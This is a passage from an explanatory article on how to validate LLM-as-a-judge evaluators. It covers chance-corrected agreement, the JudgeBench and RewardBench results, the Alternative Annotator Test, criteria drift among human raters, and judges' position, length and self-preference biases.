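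| Judge | Exact match without ties (Norman and colleagues) | Kappa (Norman and colleagues) | Agreement implied by that kappa | Agreement with ties (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83% | 0.447 | 65% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0.451 | 65% | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 0.465 | 66% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 0.437 | 64% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% | 0.440 | 64% | 58% |

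The last two columns are within about a point of each other for four of the five judges. Claude Sonnet 4 is the exception, perhaps because the two studies used different prompts, which can change how often a judge's verdict is a tie. For GPT-4o, exact match and kappa differ by 38 points, about 18 from excluding ties and 20 from correcting for chance.

Even after this correction, the paper is right that 83% agreement on MT-Bench sounds better than it is, and reporting kappa alongside it is good advice. But the paper's claim that exact match overstates a judge's ability there by 34 to 41 points combines two effects, and an evaluator whose labels have no ties should expect a much smaller gap.

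Some newer papers avoid the problem by reporting agreement both with and without ties. In *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional-support chatbots, pairs of the three judges agreed on 66% to 76% of comparisons when ties were included and 82% to 91% when they were excluded. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers advertising in chatbot replies, found that differences in how often judges declare ties change kappa as well as raw agreement, so reporting kappa alone would not solve the problem.

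### Tests with a right answer

MT-Bench measures whether a judge shares people's preferences. That is the wrong standard for many properties, because people can prefer a confident, well-written answer that is false. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) instead tests judges on pairs in which only one answer is objectively correct.

JudgeBench uses difficult questions with known answers or automatic checks, drawn from college-level exams, logic puzzles, maths competitions and coding contests. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the researchers kept only questions that it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. They then paired correct and incorrect answers to the same question, which gave 350 pairs. Because one model wrote both answers, a judge could not rely on differences in style. The method also selects questions near the limit of GPT-4o's ability, where its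 wrong answers tend to be plausible.

GPT-4o picked the correct answer in 57% of pairs when the prompt told it to write its own answer first, and in 51% with a simpler prompt. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as wrong, so a judge that tossed a fair coin each time would score only 25%. GPT-4o clearly did better than that, although Tan and colleagues describe the 51% as no better than random guessing. It was still wrong or inconsistent on almost half the pairs.

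In spring 2026, Norman and colleagues reported an exact match of 96% on the same benchmark for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Part of the jump from 57% comes from the method, since they used a different prompt and took a single verdict per pair. GPT-4o itself scored 67% in their test, so the improvement under equal conditions is from 67% to 96%.

Even the 96% may be slightly too high. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a higher exact match than Claude Opus 4.6 (0.964 against 0.956) but a lower kappa (0.841 against 0.875), which is hard to explain if both measures cover the same 350 pairs. Most likely, exact match leaves out pairs the judge called a tie. If the correct answer comes first about half the time, the kappas correspond to an exact match of about 92% for Gemini and 94% for Claude when ties count as errors.

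A high score on JudgeBench also means less in 2026 than it would have in 2024, because the wrong answers all came from GPT-4o. When Tan and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a second set of pairs, Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64% on GPT-4o's pairs to 45% on its own. Current judges can evidently recognise a 2024 model's mistakes, but new pairs would be needed to test whether they can recognise current models' mistakes. The questions have also been public for years, so some may be in training data.

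*RewardBench* is larger and easier. It combines earlier datasets on chat, safety and reasoning into pairs with a preferred and a rejected answer, and was originally meant to test reward models, which score answers during training. Norman and colleagues used 2,981 of its pairs and got kappas from 0.62 to 0.90.

The answers had to be shuffled first, because the standard software always puts the preferred answer in position A. Without shuffling, the correct label is always "A", so observed agreement and chance agreement both equal the share of cases in which the judge outputs "A", and kappa is zero however good the judge is. With shuffling, chance agreement is about one half, and the kappa formula predicts most of the gap between exact match and kappa on RewardBench.

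### Why the rankings differ

The table shows the kappas of seven of the 21 judges, with each judge's rank in brackets.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 (7) | 0.606 (9) | 0.879 (5) |
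| GPT-4o | 0.451 (8) | 0.309 (18) | 0.745 (18) |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.451 (9) | 0.487 (14) | 0.809 (14) |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |

A judge's rank on MT-Bench's preference data gives some indication of how well it recognises correct answers, but far too little to choose a judge by. Across all 21 judges, the rank correlation between MT-Bench and JudgeBench is about 0.50, and the correlation between MT-Bench and RewardBench is nearly the same. JudgeBench and RewardBench have a correlation of 0.89. Llama 3.3 70B is fifth on MT-Bench but second to last on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 climbs almost as many places from MT-Bench to JudgeBench.

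One reason is that the MT-Bench scores are close together. All 21 kappas lie within 0.135 of each other, and judges next to each other in the ranking differ by less than 0.01 on average. With 2,391 comparisons, the sampling error on each kappa is at least 0.015, so much of the order in the middle of the table could be due to chance. The labels also limit how far apart the scores can be. Two experts agreed only 63% of the time, so even an excellent judge will often disagree with whichever expert voted.

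The two benchmarks also require different abilities. A judge can often match people's preferences by relying on visible features such as clarity, tone and detail, but it usually has to be able to solve a hard maths problem to identify the correct answer. Tan and colleagues tested this by having four models answer the JudgeBench questions themselves. GPT-4o solved 55% of the questions and judged 57% of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 65% and judged 64% correctly. The two scores differed more within individual subjects. GPT-4o was better at judging maths than at doing it (75% against 59%), but worse at judging code than at writing it (60% against 74%).

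This would explain why, from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4 in the table, kappa doubled from 0.31 to 0.61 on JudgeBench but barely changed on MT-Bench. The newer models are much better at solving problems, which MT-Bench hardly measures.

Reasoning before the verdict should then help most when there is a right answer. On JudgeBench, the reasoning model o3-mini scored 71% at its lowest reasoning setting and 81% at its highest. *CodeJudgeBench* (2026), which tested 26 judges on programming tasks, found that small reasoning models such as Qwen3-8B can beat non-reasoning models of up to 70 billion parameters. With reasoning turned off, Qwen3-8B came 19th of 21 on JudgeBench in the test by Norman and colleagues. The two tests used different tasks, but an evaluator who plans to use a judge with reasoning on shouldn't rely on rankings made with it off.

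### Tests of newer judges

Several studies since the summer of 2026 have tested later models, and their results depend heavily on what information the judge is given. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten models as judges, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3. The judges decided whether Gemini 3.1 Pro had correctly answered each of 600 very difficult exam questions, with the verified answers in front of them. Their average accuracy was 96.5%.

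The task is much easier than JudgeBench, because a judge given the right answer only has to compare two answers. The labels also came partly from the judges. The researchers took the majority verdict as correct when at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning setting agreed, and they decided only the other 47 items by hand. All 60 combinations agreed on 429 items, so every judge counted as right on those. On the remaining 171, average accuracy works out to about 88%.

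The same study had the models rate the sentiment and toxicity of short texts, and compared the ratings with those of 10 to 15 people per text. No model was consistently best. GLM-5.3, for example, came first on toxicity with four combinations of prompt and rating scale and ninth of ten with two others. Rankings of judges can therefore change greatly even with the same texts and human ratings.

Judges do worse without a verified answer. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests how well they judge whether an AI agent has called the right software tools, with verdicts of correct, partly correct or wrong. On hard requests, all the judges levelled off at 77% to 82% accuracy when they weren't shown the correct calls, whatever their size.

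In specialist fields, judges often agree well with experts, but agreement varies with the criterion. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) reports kappas of 0.73 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.72 for GPT-5.4 against the majority of its legal experts. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three judges on chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Their kappas with the human consensus ranged from 0.56 to 0.75. The majority vote of the three had a kappa of 0.74 overall, but between 0.34 and 0.97 on individual criteria. The lowest was for whether the chatbot embellishes a delusion, so the overall figure would badly mislead an evaluator who cared mainly about that criterion.

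The least encouraging results come from subjective ratings of software. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses three datasets of human ratings of code summaries, descriptions of code changes and code readability. Such studies usually compare the judge with the median of several human ratings, but compare the humans only with one another. This favours the judge, because a median is less noisy than a single person's rating. The paper instead compares each person with the median of the others. On this comparison, the best judge from each original study scored below the human baseline overall. Replacing these judges with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve the results.

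They also tested whether judges do better than people on the items people disagree about most. GPT-4-turbo appeared to have an advantage on disputed code summaries, but so did a human rater when the researchers put that person in the judge's place and used the other two raters to pick out the disputed items. These items are in the group because the two raters disagreed on them, so those raters look bad and any outsider, human or machine, will seem better by comparison.

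Newer models were little better than older ones at matching people's ratings of software tasks, as on MT-Bench. Noise in the human labels may explain much of this on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 already agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Noise can't fully explain the software results, because individual people still tracked the rest of the group better than the model judges did.

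## Validating a judge for one's own property

A published benchmark score applies to a model used with a particular prompt, criterion and set of texts. An evaluator who wants to catch refund promises that break company policy will use a different prompt, criterion and texts, so the score may not carry over. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 20 datasets to see which could replace a human annotator. With their default prompt, every model they tried passed on a set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a set called Loneliness. The human annotators agreed closely on the Loneliness labels (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90), so the task was clear enough for people to label consistently. When Gemini 3.1 Pro's labels replaced a third of theirs, agreement fell to 0.57.

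A published score can also rest on few labels or on one person's judgment. Biskupski and Kleber tested their judges on 534 items across eight tasks, all labelled by one person, and only 34 of the items concerned jailbreak attacks. They also found that the best prompt depended heavily on the model, so a good result for a model is weak evidence of how it will do with someone else's prompt.

### Collecting outputs and labels

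The evaluator first needs outputs from the system under test that include many failures. If 5% of the refund bot's answers break the policy, a random sample of 200 will contain about ten violations. A judge that catches nine of the ten has a measured detection rate of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 98%. Catching 45 of 50 narrows the interval to about 79% to 96%.

Finding 50 violations usually requires a deliberate search, for instance through customer complaints or by asking the bot questions likely to cause one. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* suggests taking examples from production logs, writing them by hand or having a language model generate them. Invented failures may be more obvious than real ones, which would make the judge seem more accurate than it is. Using only failures that the judge found is also a mistake, because the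 sample will then contain none of the ones it misses.

Several people, ideally three or more, then label every output. In an example from the Chrome guide, an app wrote the motto "Experiencing the prehistoric era" for a company whose customers are children aged 5 to 10. A human labeled it "FAIL" and noted that it is too formal for kids. Notes like this take time to write, but they make it much easier to work out why two people disagreed.

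The annotators should work separately and without seeing the judge's verdict. The MT-Bench study showed that a judge's explanation can sway people, so labels from annotators who have seen the verdict will probably make the judge look better than it is.

The next step is to measure how well the annotators agree with one another, using kappa or a similar coefficient. If they agree poorly, the criterion may be unclear or they may lack the knowledge to apply it, and a better judge prompt will fix neither problem. Omar and colleagues recommend testing a judge only if human agreement is at least 0.2. They chose this very low threshold because a model that labels at random can start to pass their test when human agreement is below 0.1. For a fairly objective rule such as the refund policy, an evaluator should expect much higher agreement.

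Finally, the evaluator splits the labelled outputs, tunes the prompt on one part and tests the finished judge once on the other. Suppose someone tries 20 prompts on the same 50 violations, and each prompt would catch 90% of violations in the long run. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best prompt has about an even chance of catching at least 49 of the 50. Real prompts for one model tend to fail on the same outputs, so the best prompt's score is usually inflated by less than this, but the bias is always in the judge's favour. If the evaluator changes the prompt after seeing the test result, those outputs have become tuning data, and the next test needs new ones.

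### Sensitivity, specificity and precision

Suppose the finished judge catches 90% of violations and passes 95% of acceptable outputs. The table shows the expected counts when it checks 1,000 outputs, 5% of which are violations. Some counts include half an output because they are averages.

| | Violation | No violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the output | 45 | 47.5 | 92.5 |
| Judge passes the output | 5 | 902.5 | 907.5 |
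| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The usual measures of a judge's performance all come from these counts.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (also called recall) | Share of violations that the judge flags | 45 / 50 = 0.90 |
| Specificity | Share of acceptable outputs that the judge passes | 902.5 / 950 = 0.95 |
| Precision | Share of flags that are correct | 45 / 92.5 ≈ 0.49 |
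| Balanced accuracy | Average of sensitivity and specificity | (0.90 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.925 |

The judge flags about 92 outputs, and fewer than half of the flags are correct. Acceptable outputs outnumber violations by 19 to 1, so wrongly flagging 5% of the acceptable ones produces more false flags than correct ones. Perfect sensitivity would raise precision to only 51%, whereas raising specificity from 0.95 to 0.99 would raise it to 83%.

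Precision therefore depends on how common violations are in the test set. On 100 violations and 100 acceptable outputs, the same judge would raise 90 correct flags and 5 false ones, for a precision of 95%. Biskupski and Kleber balanced their labels and reported F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. F1 depends on the violation rate too. Our judge would have an F1 of 0.92 on balanced labels and 0.63 at a violation rate of 5%. Sensitivity and specificity do not depend on the balance in this way, so an evaluator can measure them on a sample with extra failures, as long as those failures resemble the ones in real use. The evaluator can then calculate precision for the real violation rate.

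Plain accuracy again favours the always-pass judge, by 95% to 94.75%. Balanced accuracy separates the two clearly, at 0.5 and 0.925.

Whether a precision of 49% is acceptable depends on how the flags are used. If a person reviews the flagged answers, the judge is useful because the reviewer finds 45 of the 50 violations by reading 92 answers instead of 1,000. If the bot automatically withholds every flagged answer, customers lose about 47 good answers along with the 45 bad ones. If the evaluator only wants to estimate how often the bot breaks the rule, they can use the judge's sensitivity and specificity to correct the raw flag rate of 9.25%, which is nearly double the true rate.

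### The Alternative Annotator Test

Sensitivity and specificity treat the human label, usually a majority vote, as the truth. They don't show whether a score of 0.90 is good for the task, because a single person would not always match the majority either. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes comparing the judge with each annotator in turn. The test needs at least three annotators and, in most of the paper's experiments, 50 to 100 items.

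1. Leave out one annotator, say Ann. For each item she labelled, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as Ann.
2. Find the proportion of items on which the judge's share is at least as high as Ann's, and the proportion on which Ann's is at least as high as the judge's. Ties count towards both.
3. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's proportion is higher than Ann's minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects how much cheaper the judge is. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the annotators are experts, 0.15 if they are skilled workers and 0.1 if they are crowd-workers.
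4. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct for having run several tests. They use the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false wins among the judge's wins to 5%. With three annotators, it compares the p-values, from smallest to largest, with 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027.
5. Calculate the *winning rate*, the share of annotators whom the judge has beaten. The judge passes if this is at least one half.

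The allowance means a judge can count as having beaten a person while doing slightly worse. Suppose the judge matches the others better than Ann on 15 of 100 items, worse on 20 and equally well on 65. The proportions of items on which each does at least as well as the other are 0.80 for the judge and 0.85 for Ann. If Ann is an expert, the allowance is 0.2 and the p-value is about 0.007, so the judge wins. If she is a crowd-worker, the allowance is 0.1 and the p-value is about 0.2, so it does not. An evaluator should therefore choose the allowance before seeing the results and explain the choice.

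Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Two of the models could not process images, so only four were tested on the two image tasks. The table shows how many models passed when the prompt contained no examples.

| Dataset | Task | Annotators | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAX | Name the relationship between two words | 8 crowd-workers | 2 of 6 |
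| LGBTeen | Assess emotional support for queer youth | 4 experts | 2 of 6 |
| MT-Bench | Compare two conversations | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
| Framing | Answer questions about climate articles | 4 skilled workers | 5 of 6 |
| CEBaB-A | Label sentiment about aspects of restaurants | 10 crowd-workers | 5 of 6 |
| SummEval | Rate summaries | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
| 10k Prompts | Rate the quality of prompts | 13 skilled workers | 2 of 6 |
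| CEBaB-S | Give star ratings to restaurant reviews | 10 crowd-workers | 6 of 6 |
| Lesion | Score features of skin lesions in images | 6 skilled workers | 2 of 4 |
| KiloGram | Describe abstract shapes in images | 50 crowd-workers | 1 of 4 |

Adding four labelled examples to the prompt let two models pass on SummEval, so at least one model passed on every dataset except MT-Bench. The results also varied within datasets. On Lesion, all the models passed on colour features but struggled with shape features such as asymmetry. An evaluator with several criteria should test the judge on each one separately.

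A failure on MT-Bench means only that the evidence did not show the judge to be good enough, so it does not necessarily contradict the earlier finding that GPT-4 agreed with experts about as often as they agreed with each other. The MT-Bench sample had about 82 items per annotator and two labels per item, so in most cases the judge and the left-out expert were each compared with only one other person. GPT-4o did at least as well as the left-out expert on 77% of items.

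### A weakness with rare failures

The test can go badly wrong when one label is much more common than the others. On SummEval, people gave summaries the top score for consistency 89% of the time. Mistral 7B, the weakest model on most of the other datasets, was the only model that gave the top score that often. It passed the test for consistency with the best result of any model. Calderon and colleagues regard this as a nuance in alignment that correlation misses, but it may only show that a judge can do well by nearly always giving the most common answer.

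Suppose three annotators agree perfectly on 100 of the refund bot's outputs, five of which are violations, and the judge passes everything. The judge does worse than each annotator on 5 items and ties on 95, so the gap between the proportions is only 0.05. Even with the strict allowance of 0.1, the p-value is about 0.012 for each annotator, which is low enough after the correction for the judge to beat all three without catching a single violation. Calderon and colleagues describe a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight. An evaluator looking for rare failures should use that version or a sample with extra failures, and should report sensitivity in either case.

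*AltRA-Test*, a newer method from a team that includes the original test's three inventors, handles this case better. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each, and replaces one of the three with the judge's label. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha with and without the judge. By default, the judge passes if any drop in alpha is smaller than a tenth of the human disagreement (one minus the human alpha) in at least 95% of the resamples. In the refund example, the always-pass judge would lower alpha from 1 to about 0.48 and clearly fail. Unlike the original test, *AltRA-Test* doesn't require the same people to label every item.

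Omar and colleagues tried 201 combinations of model and dataset. The judge passed in 71 (35%) with the default prompt and in 95 (47%) with the best of up to five prompting methods. The higher figure is probably a little optimistic, since they picked the best method using the same items that decided whether the judge passed. They could check the test itself on one set of images with known correct labels. There, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as a typical human annotator passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

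Both tests measure whether a judge could replace one of the annotators. If the annotators share a blind spot, a judge with the same blind spot will pass.

### When people revise the criterion

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) found that annotators often don't know what they are looking for before they start, although everything so far assumes that they do. In the study, nine people who build products with language models used EvalGen, a tool that writes automatic checks and selects the ones that best match the user's own grades. Their task was to check whether a model had correctly picked out well-known people, companies and other entities from tweets.

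As the participants graded, their criteria changed, which the paper calls *criteria drift*. Some added criteria when they saw a new kind of mistake. Others reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two participants began by failing any output that included anything but proper nouns, and later decided it was enough for most entities to be proper nouns. Several had to decide what "no hashtags" meant. One did not want "Nike" extracted from "#Nike" at all, while another only wanted the symbol removed. One participant twice failed an output that seemed fine, just to be consistent with earlier grades.

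This is a serious problem for a fixed set of human labels, because the first and last labels may reflect different rules. Shankar and colleagues propose that people revise the criteria while grading outputs, grade each criterion separately rather than give one overall mark, and review earlier outputs when a criterion changes. They doubt that criteria ever settle completely, because new outputs keep raising new cases.

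The study was small, and the participants had at most 40 minutes with a task that was not their own, so their criteria probably shifted more than those of someone who knows the product well. Starting with a practice round is still sensible. One participant thought everyone should look at 20 or more outputs before choosing criteria. The annotators can argue about the rule during that round and while tuning the prompt, then write it down and apply it unchanged to the test outputs. If a test output exposes a gap in the rule, they should note the gap for the next version.

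People may also lower their standards to suit the system. The two participants who went from "all" to "most" proper nouns may have been stating more accurately what they wanted, or they may have got used to the model's mistakes. Recording each change and the reason for it makes it easier to tell which it was.

### When more than one label is right

Some disagreements remain even after people have settled on a rule. Whether a comment is toxic, for example, can depend on the cultural context. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that the usual approach handles such items badly because it forces each person to choose one label, even if they think "toxic" and "not toxic" are both reasonable. People and judges may make that choice in different ways.

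This can lead an evaluator to choose the wrong judge. Suppose that 80 of 100 comments are clear and 20 could reasonably go either way, and that people call those 20 "not toxic" when forced to choose. Judge X gets all the clear comments right but calls the unclear ones "toxic", so it agrees with people on 80. Judge Y gets ten of the clear comments wrong but calls the unclear ones "not toxic", so it agrees with people on 90. Y scores higher even though it made ten real mistakes and X made none.

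Guerdan and colleagues propose letting human raters and the judge select every label they consider reasonable. With a yes-or-no criterion, adding a "maybe" option achieves the same thing. The evaluator can then compare how often people and the judge consider each label reasonable, but must still choose a threshold for acting on a label. If 40% of people think "toxic" is a reasonable label for a comment, a filter with a 30% threshold will remove the comment and one with a 50% threshold will keep it. Guerdan and colleagues describe the threshold as a policy choice and recommend testing whether the judge leads to the same decisions as people at the threshold the evaluator will use.

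The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, tested this with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected using forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than those selected with the new method, though the typical loss will be smaller.

For many business rules, removing the ambiguity is better than measuring it. If annotators can't agree whether "you may be able to get some money back" promises a refund, the company can decide. No one can settle what counts as toxic or helpful by such a decision, so a "maybe" option seems most worthwhile for those properties.

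### Published checklists

Norman and colleagues condense the lessons of their 21-judge study into a five-point "Minimum Viable Validation Protocol":

1. Report Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha next to raw agreement, and treat it as the main result.
2. Show each pair of answers in both orders, and report how far the share of wins for position A is from one half.
3. Run the judge at least three times at temperature zero, with caching turned off so that each run produces a new verdict.
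4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on people's preferences and one on correct answers.
5. If repeatability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

This is a good way to screen models, but it isn't enough to validate a judge for a particular property. A judge could meet all five requirements even if the evaluator has labelled none of their own system's outputs. The checks for position bias also don't apply to a judge predicate, which evaluates only one answer at a time.

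Google's guidance from October 2026 focuses more on the evaluator's own data. Lagonsin (2026) describes its three recommendations in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. The first is to have the judge score the same output several times and measure how much the scores vary, since large swings suggest that the rubric is too ambiguous. The second is to compare the judge's verdicts with those of human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance. Google warns that a lenient judge can appear accurate when most test items are valid, which is the problem with the always-pass judge. The third recommendation is to use several judges, either by giving each a single criterion or by having at least two models assess the same output.

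The advice on human experts is the most important for validity. Kappa doesn't show whether a judge misses violations or raises false alarms, so sensitivity and specificity are worth reporting too. Google suggests that comparing models can reveal a decline in the quality of judging without immediate human review. This works if only one judge gets worse. If both start to miss the same kind of violation, they will still agree, and only new human labels will reveal the problem.

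## Errors that repeat: position, length, self-preference and severity

Suppose a judge's score is the correct score plus an offset b, which is the same on every run, and a random error with variance σ². If an evaluator averages k independent runs, the expected squared error is

b² + σ²/k

Averaging over more runs reduces random variation but leaves the *systematic error*, b, unchanged. With yes-or-no verdicts, taking a majority vote over repeated runs can make the result worse. If a judge wrongly passes a particular refund violation 70% of the time, a single run catches it with probability 0.30, but a majority vote of 11 runs catches it with probability 0.08.

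Repeated runs of one prompt use the same judge model and show it the same answers in the same order, so any error that comes from the model or the order repeats in every run. To find such an error, an evaluator has to change one of the three and keep the others fixed.

### Position

Researchers test a judge for position bias by swapping the two answers and asking again. Zheng and colleagues made this test deliberately hard by having GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn MT-Bench question twice, which gave pairs of very similar answers. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude-v1 for 24%. Claude-v1 chose whichever answer came first in 75% of pairs. Its consistency rose from 24% to 56% when the researchers renamed the assistants, so the name "Assistant A" was part of the cause. These figures probably overstate the problem in ordinary use, since a judge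 has little besides position to separate two answers that are nearly the same.

In 2026, Norman and colleagues gave their judges ordinary MT-Bench pairs in both orders. Their measure of position bias, |P(A wins) − 0.5|, ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B.

Order can affect verdicts even when the measured bias is near zero. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers in both orders. It picks position A both times for 10 pairs, position B both times for another 10, and the same answer both times for the other 80. Position A wins 100 of the 200 judgements, so the measured bias is zero, but the winner of 20 pairs depends on the order. The table therefore also shows how often swapping the answers changed the verdict. The last column estimates how often rerunning the judge without swapping them would change it, based on the published share of runs that match the majority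 verdict.

| Judge (MT-Bench) | Position bias | Verdict changes after a swap | Verdict changes after a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | about 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.004 | 9.5% | about 9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.013 | 13.7% | about 11% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | about 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | about 1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | about 1% |

Minimax M2.7 has a small average position bias, but swapping the order of the outputs changes its verdicts almost as often as Qwen 3 8B's. Some of Minimax's changes are random, since a rerun in the same order would also change about 11% of its verdicts. Random variation could explain nearly all the changes for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, but it explains very few for Qwen 3 8B, where almost all are effects of position.

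The position bias column warrants some caution because the values for Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash are more than half the rate of verdict changes after a swap, which would be impossible if there were no ties. The study probably treats ties differently in the two measures.

Position bias also varies with the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest bias of 0.041 on MT-Bench. When *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on pairs of summaries, its verdict depended on the order in 908 cases. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of these, and whichever came first in only one.

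Showing the judge one answer at a time doesn't remove order effects entirely, because a rubric also lists its criteria in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that changing this order can change which answer scores highest. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with the lowest average bias, the top answer changed for 21% to 38% of prompts.

The standard remedy for position bias in pairwise comparison is to judge both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie, as Zheng and colleagues did. This can produce many ties. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries and had to choose one from each pair. GPT-OSS-120B chose the same position in both orders on 24% of pairs, the lowest share of the four, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so on 53%, the highest. The remedy would therefore turn more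 than half of DeepSeek-V3.1's comparisons into ties. Such ties are evidence more about the judge than about the summaries, so it makes sense to report them separately from pairs that the judge calls equal in both orders.

Another option, which takes less compute, is to choose the order at random for each pair. Over many questions, neither system then benefits from its position, but individual verdicts still depend on the order.

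### Length

Zheng and colleagues tested for length bias by padding 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the rephrased list in front of the original. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23, and GPT-4 failed on two. All three correctly called two identical answers a tie, so the padding misled them.

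Norman and colleagues instead calculated the correlation between each judge's verdict and the difference in length between the two answers. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They conclude that length bias has become a much smaller practical concern, at least with their comparison prompt.

However, judges can still favour padding. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, added a fixed string of harmless filler to answers from LLMBar, a set of adversarial comparisons. Their measure of verbosity bias fell from 0.547 for the small Qwen3-1.7B to about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models, so even the stronger judges showed some bias.

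The two results don't contradict each other, because the tests measure different things. A padding test keeps the content fixed, so a preference for the longer answer is clearly a mistake. But real answers rarely differ by a repeated list or a block of filler, so the test can't show how much length affects ordinary comparisons. A correlation uses ordinary answers, but it doesn't separate the effect of length from that of quality. If longer answers in the sample are better, an unbiased judge will show a positive correlation, and if they are worse, a biased judge may show none. The MT-Bench answers came from models as different as LLaMA-13B and GPT-4, so length and quality were probably related. The near-zero correlations are therefore weak evidence that judges ignore length.

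*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found a much stronger relationship with length in medical answers. Eight current models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question. Answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places better on average, after adjusting for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position in the list. Some of this advantage may be deserved, since completeness was one of the criteria and longer answers can be more complete.

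The padding test is easier to interpret for a particular application. An evaluator can add sentences that shouldn't affect the label to answers with known labels, then count how many verdicts change.

### Self-preference

A judge may also favour text that it wrote. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher win rate. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, so the researchers drew no conclusion about whether models favour their own text.

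Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare their own news summaries with summaries by the other models and by people. If two models judged only by quality and agreed about it, their preferences for their own summaries over each other's would add up to 1. The sum was greater than 1 for every pair of models, so at least one model in each pair favoured its own work relative to the other's.

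GPT-4 also recognised its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so with over 90% accuracy. Models that were better at recognising their own summaries preferred them more strongly. Panickssery and colleagues suspect that recognition causes the preference, though they accept that a correlation can't prove it.

The difficulty is separating favouritism from quality, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tries to correct for this by comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with "gold" judgements of their quality. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, identify a further problem. When a judge votes for its own wrong answer, the question is usually one that it finds hard, so it may simply be guessing. They therefore replaced the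 judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and calculated

Δ = P(vote for own wrong answer) − P(vote for another model's wrong answer)

with the same better answer as the opponent both times. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers 33.5% of the time, but Δ was −7.6 points, so it was slightly more likely to vote for other models' wrong answers. On a set of open-ended questions, Gemma 2 9B voted for its own worse answers 43.5% of the time, and Δ was 22.9 points. Across nine datasets and 16 models, the judge's uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. Even the remainder may not all be favouritism, because a judge's own wrong answer tends to reflect mistakes that it will repeat when judging.

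Most of those models are now old. Ansari and colleagues tested newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, using a measure that keeps the answer fixed and changes only the judge:

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

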